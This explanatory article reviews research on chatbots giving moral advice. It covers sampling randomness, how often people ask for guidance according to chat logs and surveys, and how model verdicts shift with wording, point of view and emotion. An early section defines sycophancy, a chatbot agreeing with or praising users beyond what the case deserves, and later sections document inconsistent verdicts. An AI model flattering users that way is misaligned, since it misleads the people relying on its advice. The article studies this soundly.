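# Chatbots as everyday moral advisors and their measured influence on users

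## What moral advice from a chatbot is

A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. People use chatbots to draft letters and fix code, but also to ask what to do about partners, parents, jobs and promises. A reply to such a question is moral advice if someone else's interests or claims are at stake and the reply states or implies what the user ought to do or who is in the wrong.

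### How a reply comes about

The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than looking up a stored verdict. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This is called sampling. Suppose a user asks whether to reveal a secret, and after the words "I think you should" the model gives "tell" a probability of 55% and "wait" 40%. Two people who type the same question can then get opposite advice, because the rest of the reply builds on the word that was picked.

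Engineers can reduce the element of chance by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same question often gets different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size varies with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks. A single reply is therefore one draw from a range of possible replies, and anyone who wants to know what a chatbot advises on a question has to ask it many times.

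### A brother's debts

Suppose a woman learns that her younger brother owes €14,000 on credit cards. He made her promise to keep it secret. Their parents, who don't know about the debt, are about to guarantee the lease on his new flat.

A woman who has lent her brother her savings might ask a chatbot whether a guarantor has to pay when a tenant defaults. She is asking for information, and the right answer does not depend on what she values. If she asks whether she should take on extra shifts to rebuild her savings, she wants personal guidance. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines this as asking what one specifically should do in one's own life, which excludes requests for facts or general opinions. If she asks whether to tell her parents her brother's secret, she still wants personal guidance, but she has obligations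 both to keep his confidence and to be honest with her parents, so any answer that leans one way is moral advice.

Moral advice can be hard to identify in real conversations. A user might ask only for help wording a message to her brother and get a draft that assumes he has behaved badly, which is moral advice she didn't request. Anthropic divided guidance into nine domains, including ethics, and filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A moral question could easily be filed under relationships or personal finance, so the size of the ethics category is a poor guide to how many moral questions people ask.

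An attempt to persuade differs from ordinary advice because somebody has chosen the conclusion before the conversation starts. A debt charity might, for example, instruct its chatbot to convince every user to tell their family about their debt. Experimenters have often studied this kind of directed argument, mostly on political topics. Psychologists also use "persuasion" for the effect alone, meaning that a person's judgement changed after reading something, whether or not anyone intended it to. Ordinary advice can persuade in that sense.

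It also matters how a user comes to share a chatbot's judgement. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, point out that you can learn that it is raining because a friend tells you, or because the friend points at the window and you look. Moral deference is like taking the friend's word. It means adopting a moral judgement because someone else gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. The woman defers if she decides to tell her parents because the chatbot seems to know about these things, but not if the reply points out that her parents are about to take on a risk they can't see and she recognises for herself that this matters. A person may also be partly convinced by an argument and partly reassured by its source.

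*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reviews the debate over moral deference and reports that many philosophers think pure deference is a poor way to form moral beliefs. One objection is that it stunts a person's own moral understanding, and another is that it is inauthentic. Writers who care mainly about outcomes object less, since deferring to a better judge should produce better decisions, but this defence works only if the chatbot is a better judge than the user. If the chatbot turns out to be unreliable, beliefs that rest on its authority lose their support, though any good reasons it gave still hold.

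Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the case deserves, for instance by saying that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user based only on the user's account. Advice-following is a person's later report that they did what the chatbot suggested. It is separate from a change of judgement, because the woman could come to believe that she should tell her parents and still not tell them.

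### Rules, consequences and the trolley problem

Much research on moral judgement takes its test cases from a philosophical puzzle that Philippa Foot introduced and Thomson (1985) developed into its best-known forms in *The Trolley Problem*. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks the bystander may do so. In the bridge case, the bystander is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him over the railing would kill him and save the five. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

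In each case one person dies and five live, so the cases are hard to distinguish by their results alone. Under consequentialism, the right choice is the one that brings about the best state of affairs. Utilitarianism, the most familiar version of consequentialism, measures states of affairs by welfare, usually added up across everyone. By simple utilitarian reasoning, the bystander should turn the trolley in one case and push the man in the other. Deontological theories judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral rule or duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar forms of these theories hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Pushing the man is a standard example of such a choice.

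Deontologists can accept turning the trolley, and many do. On Thomson's account, the bystander at the switch makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, without using means that violate anyone's rights. If the trolley happened to miss the man on the side track, turning it would have done him no wrong, whereas toppling someone off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he is unharmed. Approval of the switch therefore reveals little about which theory a person leans towards. The footbridge case separates the theories better, although some consequentialists judge general rules, rather than single acts, by their results and so can reject toppling the man.

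*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* analysed 70,000 people's responses to three sacrificial dilemmas and found the same order of acceptability in every country, though the level of acceptance varied a good deal.

Both styles of reasoning apply to the brother's case. A consequence-based reply would estimate what happens if the parents sign in ignorance, and what happens if the brother feels betrayed and hides his next debt. A rule-based reply would begin with the promise. It could also include duties the woman owes her brother and parents because they are family, a kind of partiality that critics say consequentialism cannot easily accommodate. It might not settle the matter, because her promise to her brother conflicts with her duty of honesty to her parents.

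Landes, Francis and Everett doubt that answers about trolleys apply to questions like hers. Hardly anyone ever has to choose whom a trolley kills, but people regularly choose between their own interests and other people's, over things as small as the last slice of pizza, and they are likelier to ask a chatbot about those choices. A person may have firm views about a brother and none about trolleys, or the reverse, so how much advice influences people in one setting is weak evidence of how much it influences them in the other.

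### Moral agents and moral advisors

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes or acts on moral judgements, but researchers disagree about what else the term requires. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reserve it for machines that reason morally about a situation without real-time input from a human user. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) use it more broadly, to include both "implicitly ethical" machines, whose designers built them to avoid unethical consequences, and "explicitly ethical" ones, whose designers intend them to behave ethically.

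An artificial moral advisor gives people moral advice and leaves the decision to them. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, imagined software that would work from the user's own principles. It would ask users what they think is appropriate in various situations, derive a set of rules from their answers, gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those rules. Its recommendations would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." A general-purpose chatbot also acts as a moral advisor but isn't designed this way. The woman with the indebted brother can get an answer without stating any principles, and that answer may weigh loyalty against honesty in a way she would reject if she saw it spelled out.

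Before chatbots were widely used, the debate about building artificial moral agents was mostly about robots. Machine ethicists, who study how to build ethical behaviour into machines, argued that robots would inevitably enter hospitals, homes and battlefields, and would need moral reasoning to avoid harming people and to win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that guards, sensors and limits on where a machine operates are the usual way to make dangerous machines safe. They added that software can work in life-and-death settings while a human makes the moral decisions. For example, a program can listen to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack while the operator decides what to do. They wanted commercial development of artificial moral agents to stop until machine ethicists had given good reasons for building them. Anderson and colleagues published a reply the following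 year.

### Logs, surveys and experiments

Evidence about chatbots as advisors comes from three kinds of study, and each leaves a different gap.

Conversation logs capture users' real questions in their own words, along with the chatbot's replies. To protect privacy, company researchers generally have a model read them. At Anthropic, Claude reads a sample, answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, and passes on only totals and descriptions of groups. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one, and it can label mere agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The company's published accuracy checks covered the topics of conversations, not judgements about how the chatbot behaved. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate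 how common something is, and treats the free-form descriptions as illustration.

Even perfect sorting of transcripts would leave out most of what matters about influence, because a transcript doesn't show whether the user's mind changed, whom they would have asked otherwise, or what they did afterward.

Outsiders also can do little to check the companies' figures. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. In response, Reuel and colleagues pooled 24,521 conversations from seven datasets collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its data, but they never saw the conversations themselves, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Outsiders can read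 the conversations in public datasets, but Anthropic says these lean towards casual use.

Researchers can use surveys to reach users of every chatbot, as well as people who use none, and to collect data on age, trust and motives. The results depend on respondents' memory and candour, and on who agrees to take part. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a message to a sister may not remember it as asking for moral advice. Surveys also cannot easily establish cause. If people who trust chatbots consult them more often, either the trust or the habit may have come first. A person who reports following a chatbot's advice may have intended to do the same thing anyway.

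In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives which treatment. In their first study, Landes, Francis and Everett gave participants the same kind of model-written advice on everyday dilemmas but attributed it either to a language model or to a human philosopher. With enough participants, chance spreads stubborn, trusting and distracted people about evenly between the groups, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the attribution. However, participants are typically paid to judge invented dilemmas, and it is easier to be open-minded about a stranger's family than about one's own. Experiments also cannot show how often people seek such advice unprompted.

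### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people rate, from 0 to 100, how strong the sister's duty is to tell her parents about her brother's debts. Before rating, a randomly chosen half read a chatbot's advice to tell them, and the other half read no advice. The average rating is 58 with advice and 50 without. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings scatter around the average, is 20 in both groups.

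The effect size, which researchers write as *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

*d* = (58 − 50) / 20 = 0.4

Dividing by the spread lets readers compare this result with one from a study that used a seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that the average person who read the advice gave a higher rating than about 66% of those who did not. It does not show how many people changed their minds, because an average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

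Another two hundred people would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points, which excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be slight or fairly large. With only 25 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −3 to 19. Because that range includes zero, the study would be too small to tell whether the advice had an effect.

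These calculations assume that the researchers chose their question beforehand. If they instead asked ten unrelated questions and reported only the most striking result, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero, even if the advice had no effect on any of the answers. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis in a dated record before they collect data, so that readers can compare the plan with the published paper. Landes, Francis and Everett state that they did not preregister their first study, but they released its data, materials and analysis code, so readers can rerun the analysis even though they can't check it against a dated plan.

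## How often people ask chatbots what they should do

In three large studies of chatbot logs, questions about people's own lives made up about 2% to 6% of use, depending on what the researchers counted. So many people use chatbots that even 2% can mean hundreds of millions of messages a week. Moral questions are much harder to count because users rarely label them as moral.

### Messages to ChatGPT

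*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used ChatGPT's logs to sample one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model, gpt-5-mini, assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. "Relationships and personal reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages.

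With a sample that large, chance could move the figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the definition matters far more. The model assigned each message a single topic, so messages from the woman with the indebted brother could fall under different topics. If she asked whether to tell her parents, the model would probably label the message as relationships. A request for help with a text to her brother fits "personal writing or communication", and a question about how to raise an awkward subject fits "how-to advice", which accounted for another 8.5% of messages.

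Some of the 1.9% may not be requests. Using a separate set of labels, the researchers classed 11% of all messages as "expressing", meaning that the user voiced a view or feeling without seeking information or wanting a task done. These messages were especially common in the group of topics that includes relationships. Another 49% were "asking", which covers any request for information or advice that might help someone understand or decide something. That label includes asking who was president after Lincoln as well as which health plan to choose, so it is far too broad to measure how often people seek personal advice.

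The sample excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who said they were under 18, weren't logged in, or had opted out of having their messages used for training. People discussing something private have more reason to delete a chat or opt out, so the true share could be somewhat higher than 1.9%, though there is no way to tell by how much from the remaining messages.

### Conversations with Claude

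Anthropic has published two counts, about a year apart. One, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), counted "affective" conversations, in which people talk to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. They might want advice about someone in their life, coaching, counselling, company, or romantic or sexual role play. From about 4.5 million conversations on free and Pro accounts, the researchers had Claude remove those whose main purpose was to produce text, such as stories and blog posts, and then sort the rest. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so most of the 2.9% was advice, coaching or counselling.

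Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the sampling dates as 6 to 18 April 2025 and reports a check of Claude's classifications. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and Claude's labels for conversation type matched theirs 84.3% of the time. That is decent agreement for categories with such unclear boundaries, but small errors can matter a lot when counting something rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a hundred, those mistakes would add about one percentage point, a third of the reported figure.

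For its 2026 study, Anthropic instead counted requests for personal guidance. It filtered a million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some of the questions were high-stakes, including ones about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

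### Why the figures are not a trend

In order of date, the three results look like a steep rise.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, one from each sampled conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 study | Claude conversations | April 2025 | Affective conversations | 2.9% |
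| Anthropic, 2026 study | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | March and April 2026 | Personal guidance | About 6% |

Much of the rise comes from a change in what was counted. Health and money questions account for 38% of the guidance conversations in the 2026 study. Most of them would not have counted in 2025, when Anthropic excluded requests for medical information and had no category for personal finance. Without those two domains, the 2026 share drops from 5.9% to about 3.7%. But the 2025 study included people who wanted company, who would count in 2026 only if they also asked what to do.

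For relationships alone, the apparent rise becomes a fall. They make up 12% of the 2026 guidance conversations, or 0.7% of the whole sample, compared with 1.9% on ChatGPT about a year earlier. This doesn't show that people lost interest in asking about relationships, because the ChatGPT category also includes personal reflection and the two products have different users.

The measured share of guidance also depends on whether researchers count every conversation or only one per person. Suppose ten people use a chatbot in a week. One is a programmer who starts eleven conversations about code. The other nine start one conversation each, and one of them asks for guidance. Guidance makes up 5% of the twenty conversations, but 10% if the researchers keep only one per person. Anthropic's filter for unique users in 2026 could have raised the share of guidance in this way, if heavy users mostly bring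 other kinds of work.

The share of conversations in which people seek guidance depends on what else they use the chatbot for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several companies' usage reports, lists computer and mathematical tasks as 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026. On ChatGPT, programming, calculation and data analysis together made up less than 8% of messages in the sample that Chatterji and colleagues used. If half of Claude's technical conversations moved to another tool, the guidance share would rise from about 6% to about 7%, even if people asked for no more advice than before.

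Newer reports do not extend the series. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produces. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* notes that, by this measure, 93% of conversations produced an "artifact" of some kind. A draft message to a brother might well count as an artifact, but the label would not show whether the user had also asked if sending it was right.

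Measuring a trend requires applying the same classifier to the same product at different dates. Chatterji and colleagues did this for their broader labels. Between July 2024 and the middle of 2025, "practical guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health and creative ideas, stayed at about 29% of ChatGPT messages. "Expressing", where users say what they think or feel, grew from just under 8% to 13.8%. This growth is some evidence of more personal use, but it doesn't show that a larger share of messages asked for advice.

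### From a share to a volume

By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. Applying the 1.9% share to that total gives

0.019 × 18 billion ≈ 340 million messages a week.

These are messages, not people. Someone who is working through a quarrel might send thirty in an evening.

The figure of 340 million is also a rough estimate. It combines a share averaged over more than a year with a total from the month after that period ended. The researchers sampled one message from each conversation, so long conversations counted no more than short ones. If conversations about relationships tend to be longer than others, the number of messages on the topic is higher than 340 million. It seems safest to read the figure as "hundreds of millions".

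The number of relationship messages almost certainly grew a great deal, though the change in their share is less certain. ChatGPT users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. The share about relationships would have had to fall by more than four fifths in that year to keep the number of these messages from rising, and nothing in the study suggests so large a drop.

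### How many of the questions are moral

None of these categories matches moral advice. The closest is "ethics", one of the nine domains in Anthropic's 2026 study. It was not among the four largest, so it made up at most 11% of guidance conversations, or about 0.6% of the sample. Its share was probably well below that, because ethics, parenting, law, spirituality and personal development together made up about a quarter of guidance conversations.

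Even an exact figure for the ethics domain would leave out general questions, such as whether it is ever right to break a promise, because Anthropic did not count them as guidance. It would also leave out moral questions that came up under other topics, such as a father asking whether to read his daughter's messages (parenting) or an employee asking what to do about a colleague's false expense claims (work). Moral language also appears in unexpected contexts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users asked "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating, careers and gaming.

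Outside researchers have to use public logs to count moral questions directly. They most often use WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing what they typed. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the latest version covers April 2023 to July 2025.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, come closest to an estimate. They took 10,000 English-language opening requests from WildChat and had a model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out those that sought personal advice. It found 92, or 0.9%. The model then scored how relevant each request was to 19 human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values go together and distant ones pull apart. The circle has four regions:

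- openness to change, which includes independence and excitement;
- conservation, which includes security and tradition;
- self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power;
- self-transcendence, which includes care for others and concern for nature.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh counted a conflict whenever at least two values from different regions were central to a request. They found conflicts in 23 of the 92 advice requests (25%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17% to 35%.

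Conflicts of values in this sense don't match moral questions exactly. Someone choosing between a secure job and a year of travel has a conflict between security and excitement, though perhaps nobody else has a claim on the decision. The method can also miss moral conflicts, because loyalty and care for others are in the same region of the circle. If those were the only central values in the sister's question, the method would not count it as a conflict, even though she can't fully meet her obligations to both her brother and her parents.

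Poole and Jahanbakhsh rightly call their estimate conservative, since they looked only at the opening request. Many people raise a delicate subject indirectly. If the sister began by asking what a guarantor is liable for and mentioned the promise five messages later, they would not count her.

Two other teams searched public logs for material to test models with. The numbers they found in the process are of some interest, though neither team was trying to measure how common such questions are.

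Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 WildChat conversations. They then used a model to select serious moral or existential questions to which religion would be relevant but in which the user hadn't mentioned it. About 4,500 remained, fewer than 0.4%. The filter kept questions like "Do I have a duty to forgive someone who betrayed me?" but also "What happens after death?", which isn't a request for moral advice. It removed requests for ordinary practical advice, which would include many small moral questions.

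*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for advice requests that involved risk. The researchers began with 898,550 opening messages from WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept the 15% whose wording was closest to phrases such as "What should I do?", and a model classified 6,610 of those, or 0.7% of the starting set, as seeking advice on something risky. Another model then narrowed these to requests for an opinion that had several equally reasonable answers, which left 143, or about one in 6,300 of the opening messages. Moral dilemmas often have several equally reasonable answers, but so do many gambles and investments.

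All three searches relied on WildChat, so their results are not independent. Its users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that little is known about who they are, and that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. Before starting, users had to agree in a pop-up that their data "may be published or shared". Some still typed in sensitive details, but others might well have decided after reading the notice to ask about a family secret elsewhere.

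These differences also affect the companies' own studies, since both OpenAI and Anthropic used WildChat to test their classifiers. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude's logs in 2026, the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. OpenAI may have had less trouble, since ChatGPT's traffic could be closer to WildChat's, but good agreement on a public dataset does not guarantee it on private conversations.

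If a quarter of ChatGPT's 340 million weekly relationship and reflection messages involve a conflict of values, as a quarter of the advice requests in WildChat did, that would be about 85 million messages, or between 60 and 120 million using the ends of the confidence interval. This assumption could easily be wrong, and value conflicts are only a stand-in for moral questions. Still, the weekly number of moral questions would fall below a million only if they made up fewer than one in 300 of these messages.

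A much looser definition gives a far higher number. The Stanford group in Anthropic's programme found that people delegated "consequential" tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of about 250,000 Claude conversations. A count of what people ask should probably leave out tasks like drafting an eviction notice, because a landlord who delegates that hasn't asked Claude whether to evict anyone.

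### Why surveys give higher numbers

Personal advice tends to look far more common in surveys than in chat logs. Both can be right, because log studies report the share of messages or conversations about a topic, while surveys usually report the share of people who have ever raised it, or have done so in the past month or year.

The same share of messages in chat logs can correspond to very different shares of users in a survey. In July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.9% of those messages were about relationships and personal reflection, the average user sent one every two weeks, or about 25 a year. If every user sent that many, all of them could truthfully tell a survey that they had discussed such things with ChatGPT in the past year. If 5% of users sent all of these messages, at about ten a week each, only that 5% would say yes.

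Researchers would have to follow individual users over time to find out which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic's 2025 study did not. Its appendix reports that no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, so a handful of very active people did not produce the 2.9%. But a random sample of conversations will often include only one from a frequent user, and Anthropic cautions that the result does not rule out heavy users.

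Survey results also depend on who is in the sample. Chatterji and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of American adults had used ChatGPT in late 2024. If half of those users had asked it about a relationship, a survey of users would report 50% and a survey of all adults 14%. The wording of the question can change the result just as much. Someone who once asked how to remove a wine stain could answer yes to "Have you ever asked a chatbot for advice?" Respondents can also count every chatbot they have used, whereas each company's logs cover only its own chatbots.

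Chatterji and colleagues were wary of self-reports in general, and especially of a widely quoted 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders gathered and labelled Reddit and Quora posts and online articles rather than surveying users, and Chatterji and colleagues think this probably gave an unrepresentative picture. The objection is fair, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that tidied up a spreadsheet. The ranking may therefore reflect which uses people find worth discussing more than how often they occur.

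Log studies don't measure how important a conversation is to the user. They count a question about leaving a marriage the same as a request for a synonym. If people ask for serious advice twice a year and act on it, the advice could matter a great deal to them and still make up a tiny share of messages.

### Whom else people ask

The weight people give a chatbot's answer probably depends on whether they have heard other answers. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people who sought guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or digital sources.

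The 22% is best read as a minimum. People don't normally list everyone they have already spoken to when they ask a question, and some of the other 78% will have talked to a friend the next day. The figure also covers very different kinds of support, from using a search engine to talking to a sister.

Some users told Claude that they were using AI because they could not get to or afford a professional. Anthropic does not say how many did, and they seem more likely to have said this about legal or medical questions than about moral ones, since few people would think of hiring someone for moral advice. For a question about a brother's debts, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a friend or relative, but the woman's promise makes it hard for her to ask one. She can ask a chatbot without telling anyone in the family.

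## How steady and how sound the advice is

Two people with the same dilemma can get opposite verdicts from the same chatbot because of random sampling, or because they tell the story or phrase the question differently. ChatGPT was already giving contradictory answers to moral questions in December 2022. Researchers have since measured several causes separately, and newer models are steadier in some respects but not all.

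### Chance

Suppose that when the woman with the indebted brother asks what to do, the model advises telling her parents with probability 0.6 and keeping the secret with probability 0.4. Two users who type the same question get opposite advice if one gets "tell" and the other gets "keep quiet", which can happen in two ways:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

If a model gives one answer to a moral question 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40% of the time, two users who each ask once will get different answers 48% of the time, nearly as often as two coin tosses would differ. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.95, the figure falls to 9.5%. In the 60–40 case, even if each user asked 15 times and took the majority answer, they would still disagree about a third of the time.

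Dilemmas this close seem to be uncommon in researchers' test sets. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each. The yes-or-no verdict changed between runs on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. A dilemma on which a model splits 60–40 would produce mixed verdicts in 72% of such three-run tests, so probably no model had many more than ten of them. Everyday questions may divide the models' verdicts more evenly, though. Madur's set includes famous puzzles such as the trolley cases, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, and three of the five models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

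### Wording

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. To separate wording from substance, they had one model edit each post in several ways and four other models judge whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

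The table's second column gives the share of unedited posts on which three runs did not all agree. The other columns give the share of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Unedited, three runs | Trivial edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks | Reasons before verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% |
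| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed the verdict on only 7.5% of posts. The researchers attribute most of these changes to chance, since 8.3% of unedited posts also got mixed verdicts across three runs. But each edited post was run only once, which left less room for chance variation. Chance alone would change the verdict in a single run on about 3% to 6% of posts, so trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own.

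The form of the question can matter much more. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you approve of telling them?" should answer "yes" to "Do you oppose telling them?" In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on such pairs, using twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million calls. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off. It answered "no" to nearly everything, so it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an act when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang also swapped the order of the two options, and traced 70 of those points to the words themselves and 21 to their order.

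GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no such gap. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model still leaned towards whichever option affirmed the question, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. At its lowest reasoning setting, the lean was 42 points.

These biases largely disappeared when Huang let the models state a decision in their own words. About 97.5% of those replies chose one course of action, and the replies agreed well with the models' separate ratings of the same acts. A user who lays out the options and asks what to do is therefore probably less exposed to these biases than one who asks "Would it be wrong to tell them?"

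### Who tells the story

Changing the point of view altered about a quarter of verdicts, more than any other edit to the posts themselves. A model's probabilities depend on all the text it is given, including how the facts are worded. A chatty first-person confession and a formal account of "the main person" resemble different kinds of writing in the training data, where they tend to be followed by different kinds of judgement.

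The effect attributed to "point of view" may come mostly from the change of genre, or from the instructions, which also varied with the format. The original posts were already in the first person. Edits that kept the first person and only removed the language of the Reddit forum changed 21.3% of verdicts, while edits that moved the posts to the third person changed 27.3%. Switching from "I" to "she" may therefore add only a few points.

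How often a verdict changed depended heavily on the original verdict. Across all kinds of edits, it changed 8.9% of the time when the model first found the other person at fault and 54% of the time when it first found no one at fault. Not every change matters to the user, since some only move the blame from "you" to "both of you". About 58% of changes reversed whether the narrator was at fault at all, or roughly 7% of all verdicts on edited posts.

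One man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, remarks of this kind slightly increased blame of the narrator, and a remark that most people thought the narrator had overreacted increased it more. Changing a verdict in response to such remarks isn't always a fault, because if everyone who knows the couple thinks he overreacted, that is some evidence that he did.

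### Stray context and emotion

When people bring a chatbot a dilemma, they have usually said something else first, perhaps a complaint about their day. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 morally irrelevant short texts and images, of things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. They tested GPT-4.1 and several small open models, most with three or four billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

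On ambiguous dilemmas, the texts moved the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. This is not the share of verdicts that changed, because a drop from 95% to 85% leaves the more likely answer the same. With that drop, though, the chance that two users get opposite answers rises from 9.5% to 25.5%.

In the clearest cases, where one option plainly broke a moral rule, Llama-3.2-3B was about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the better option when an unpleasant text preceded the question than when no text did. Most of this drop came from adding any text at all rather than from the text's mood, since unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones.

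Larger models may handle irrelevant details better. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar's group added irrelevant material to 1,000 cases and found that capable models still picked out the morally relevant features, while a model with half a billion parameters did not. However, a model can identify the right considerations and still weigh them differently.

Emotion in the dilemma itself can also shift a model's judgment. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to one-line situations, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and had seven models rate how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7. Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen-3-8B was the most sensitive model, and its ratings of contested situations rose by 1.21 points with positive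 feelings and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

Saim and Jiang also report that adding emotion reversed up to 20% of binary judgements. They tested this on a separate set of claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. In a reversal, the unreasonable claims outscored the reasonable ones once an emotion was added. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't mean that one in five everyday verdicts would change.

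Some emotions may be relevant to moral judgement. Remorse is a negative emotion, yet it led the models to judge acts more acceptable, perhaps because it suggests something about the person. Moral theories differ on whether remorse should change a judgement of the act itself.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

A model writes one token at a time, so if it gives its verdict first, the explanation has to fit that verdict. When it starts with reasons, the verdict builds on whichever considerations it happened to write down.

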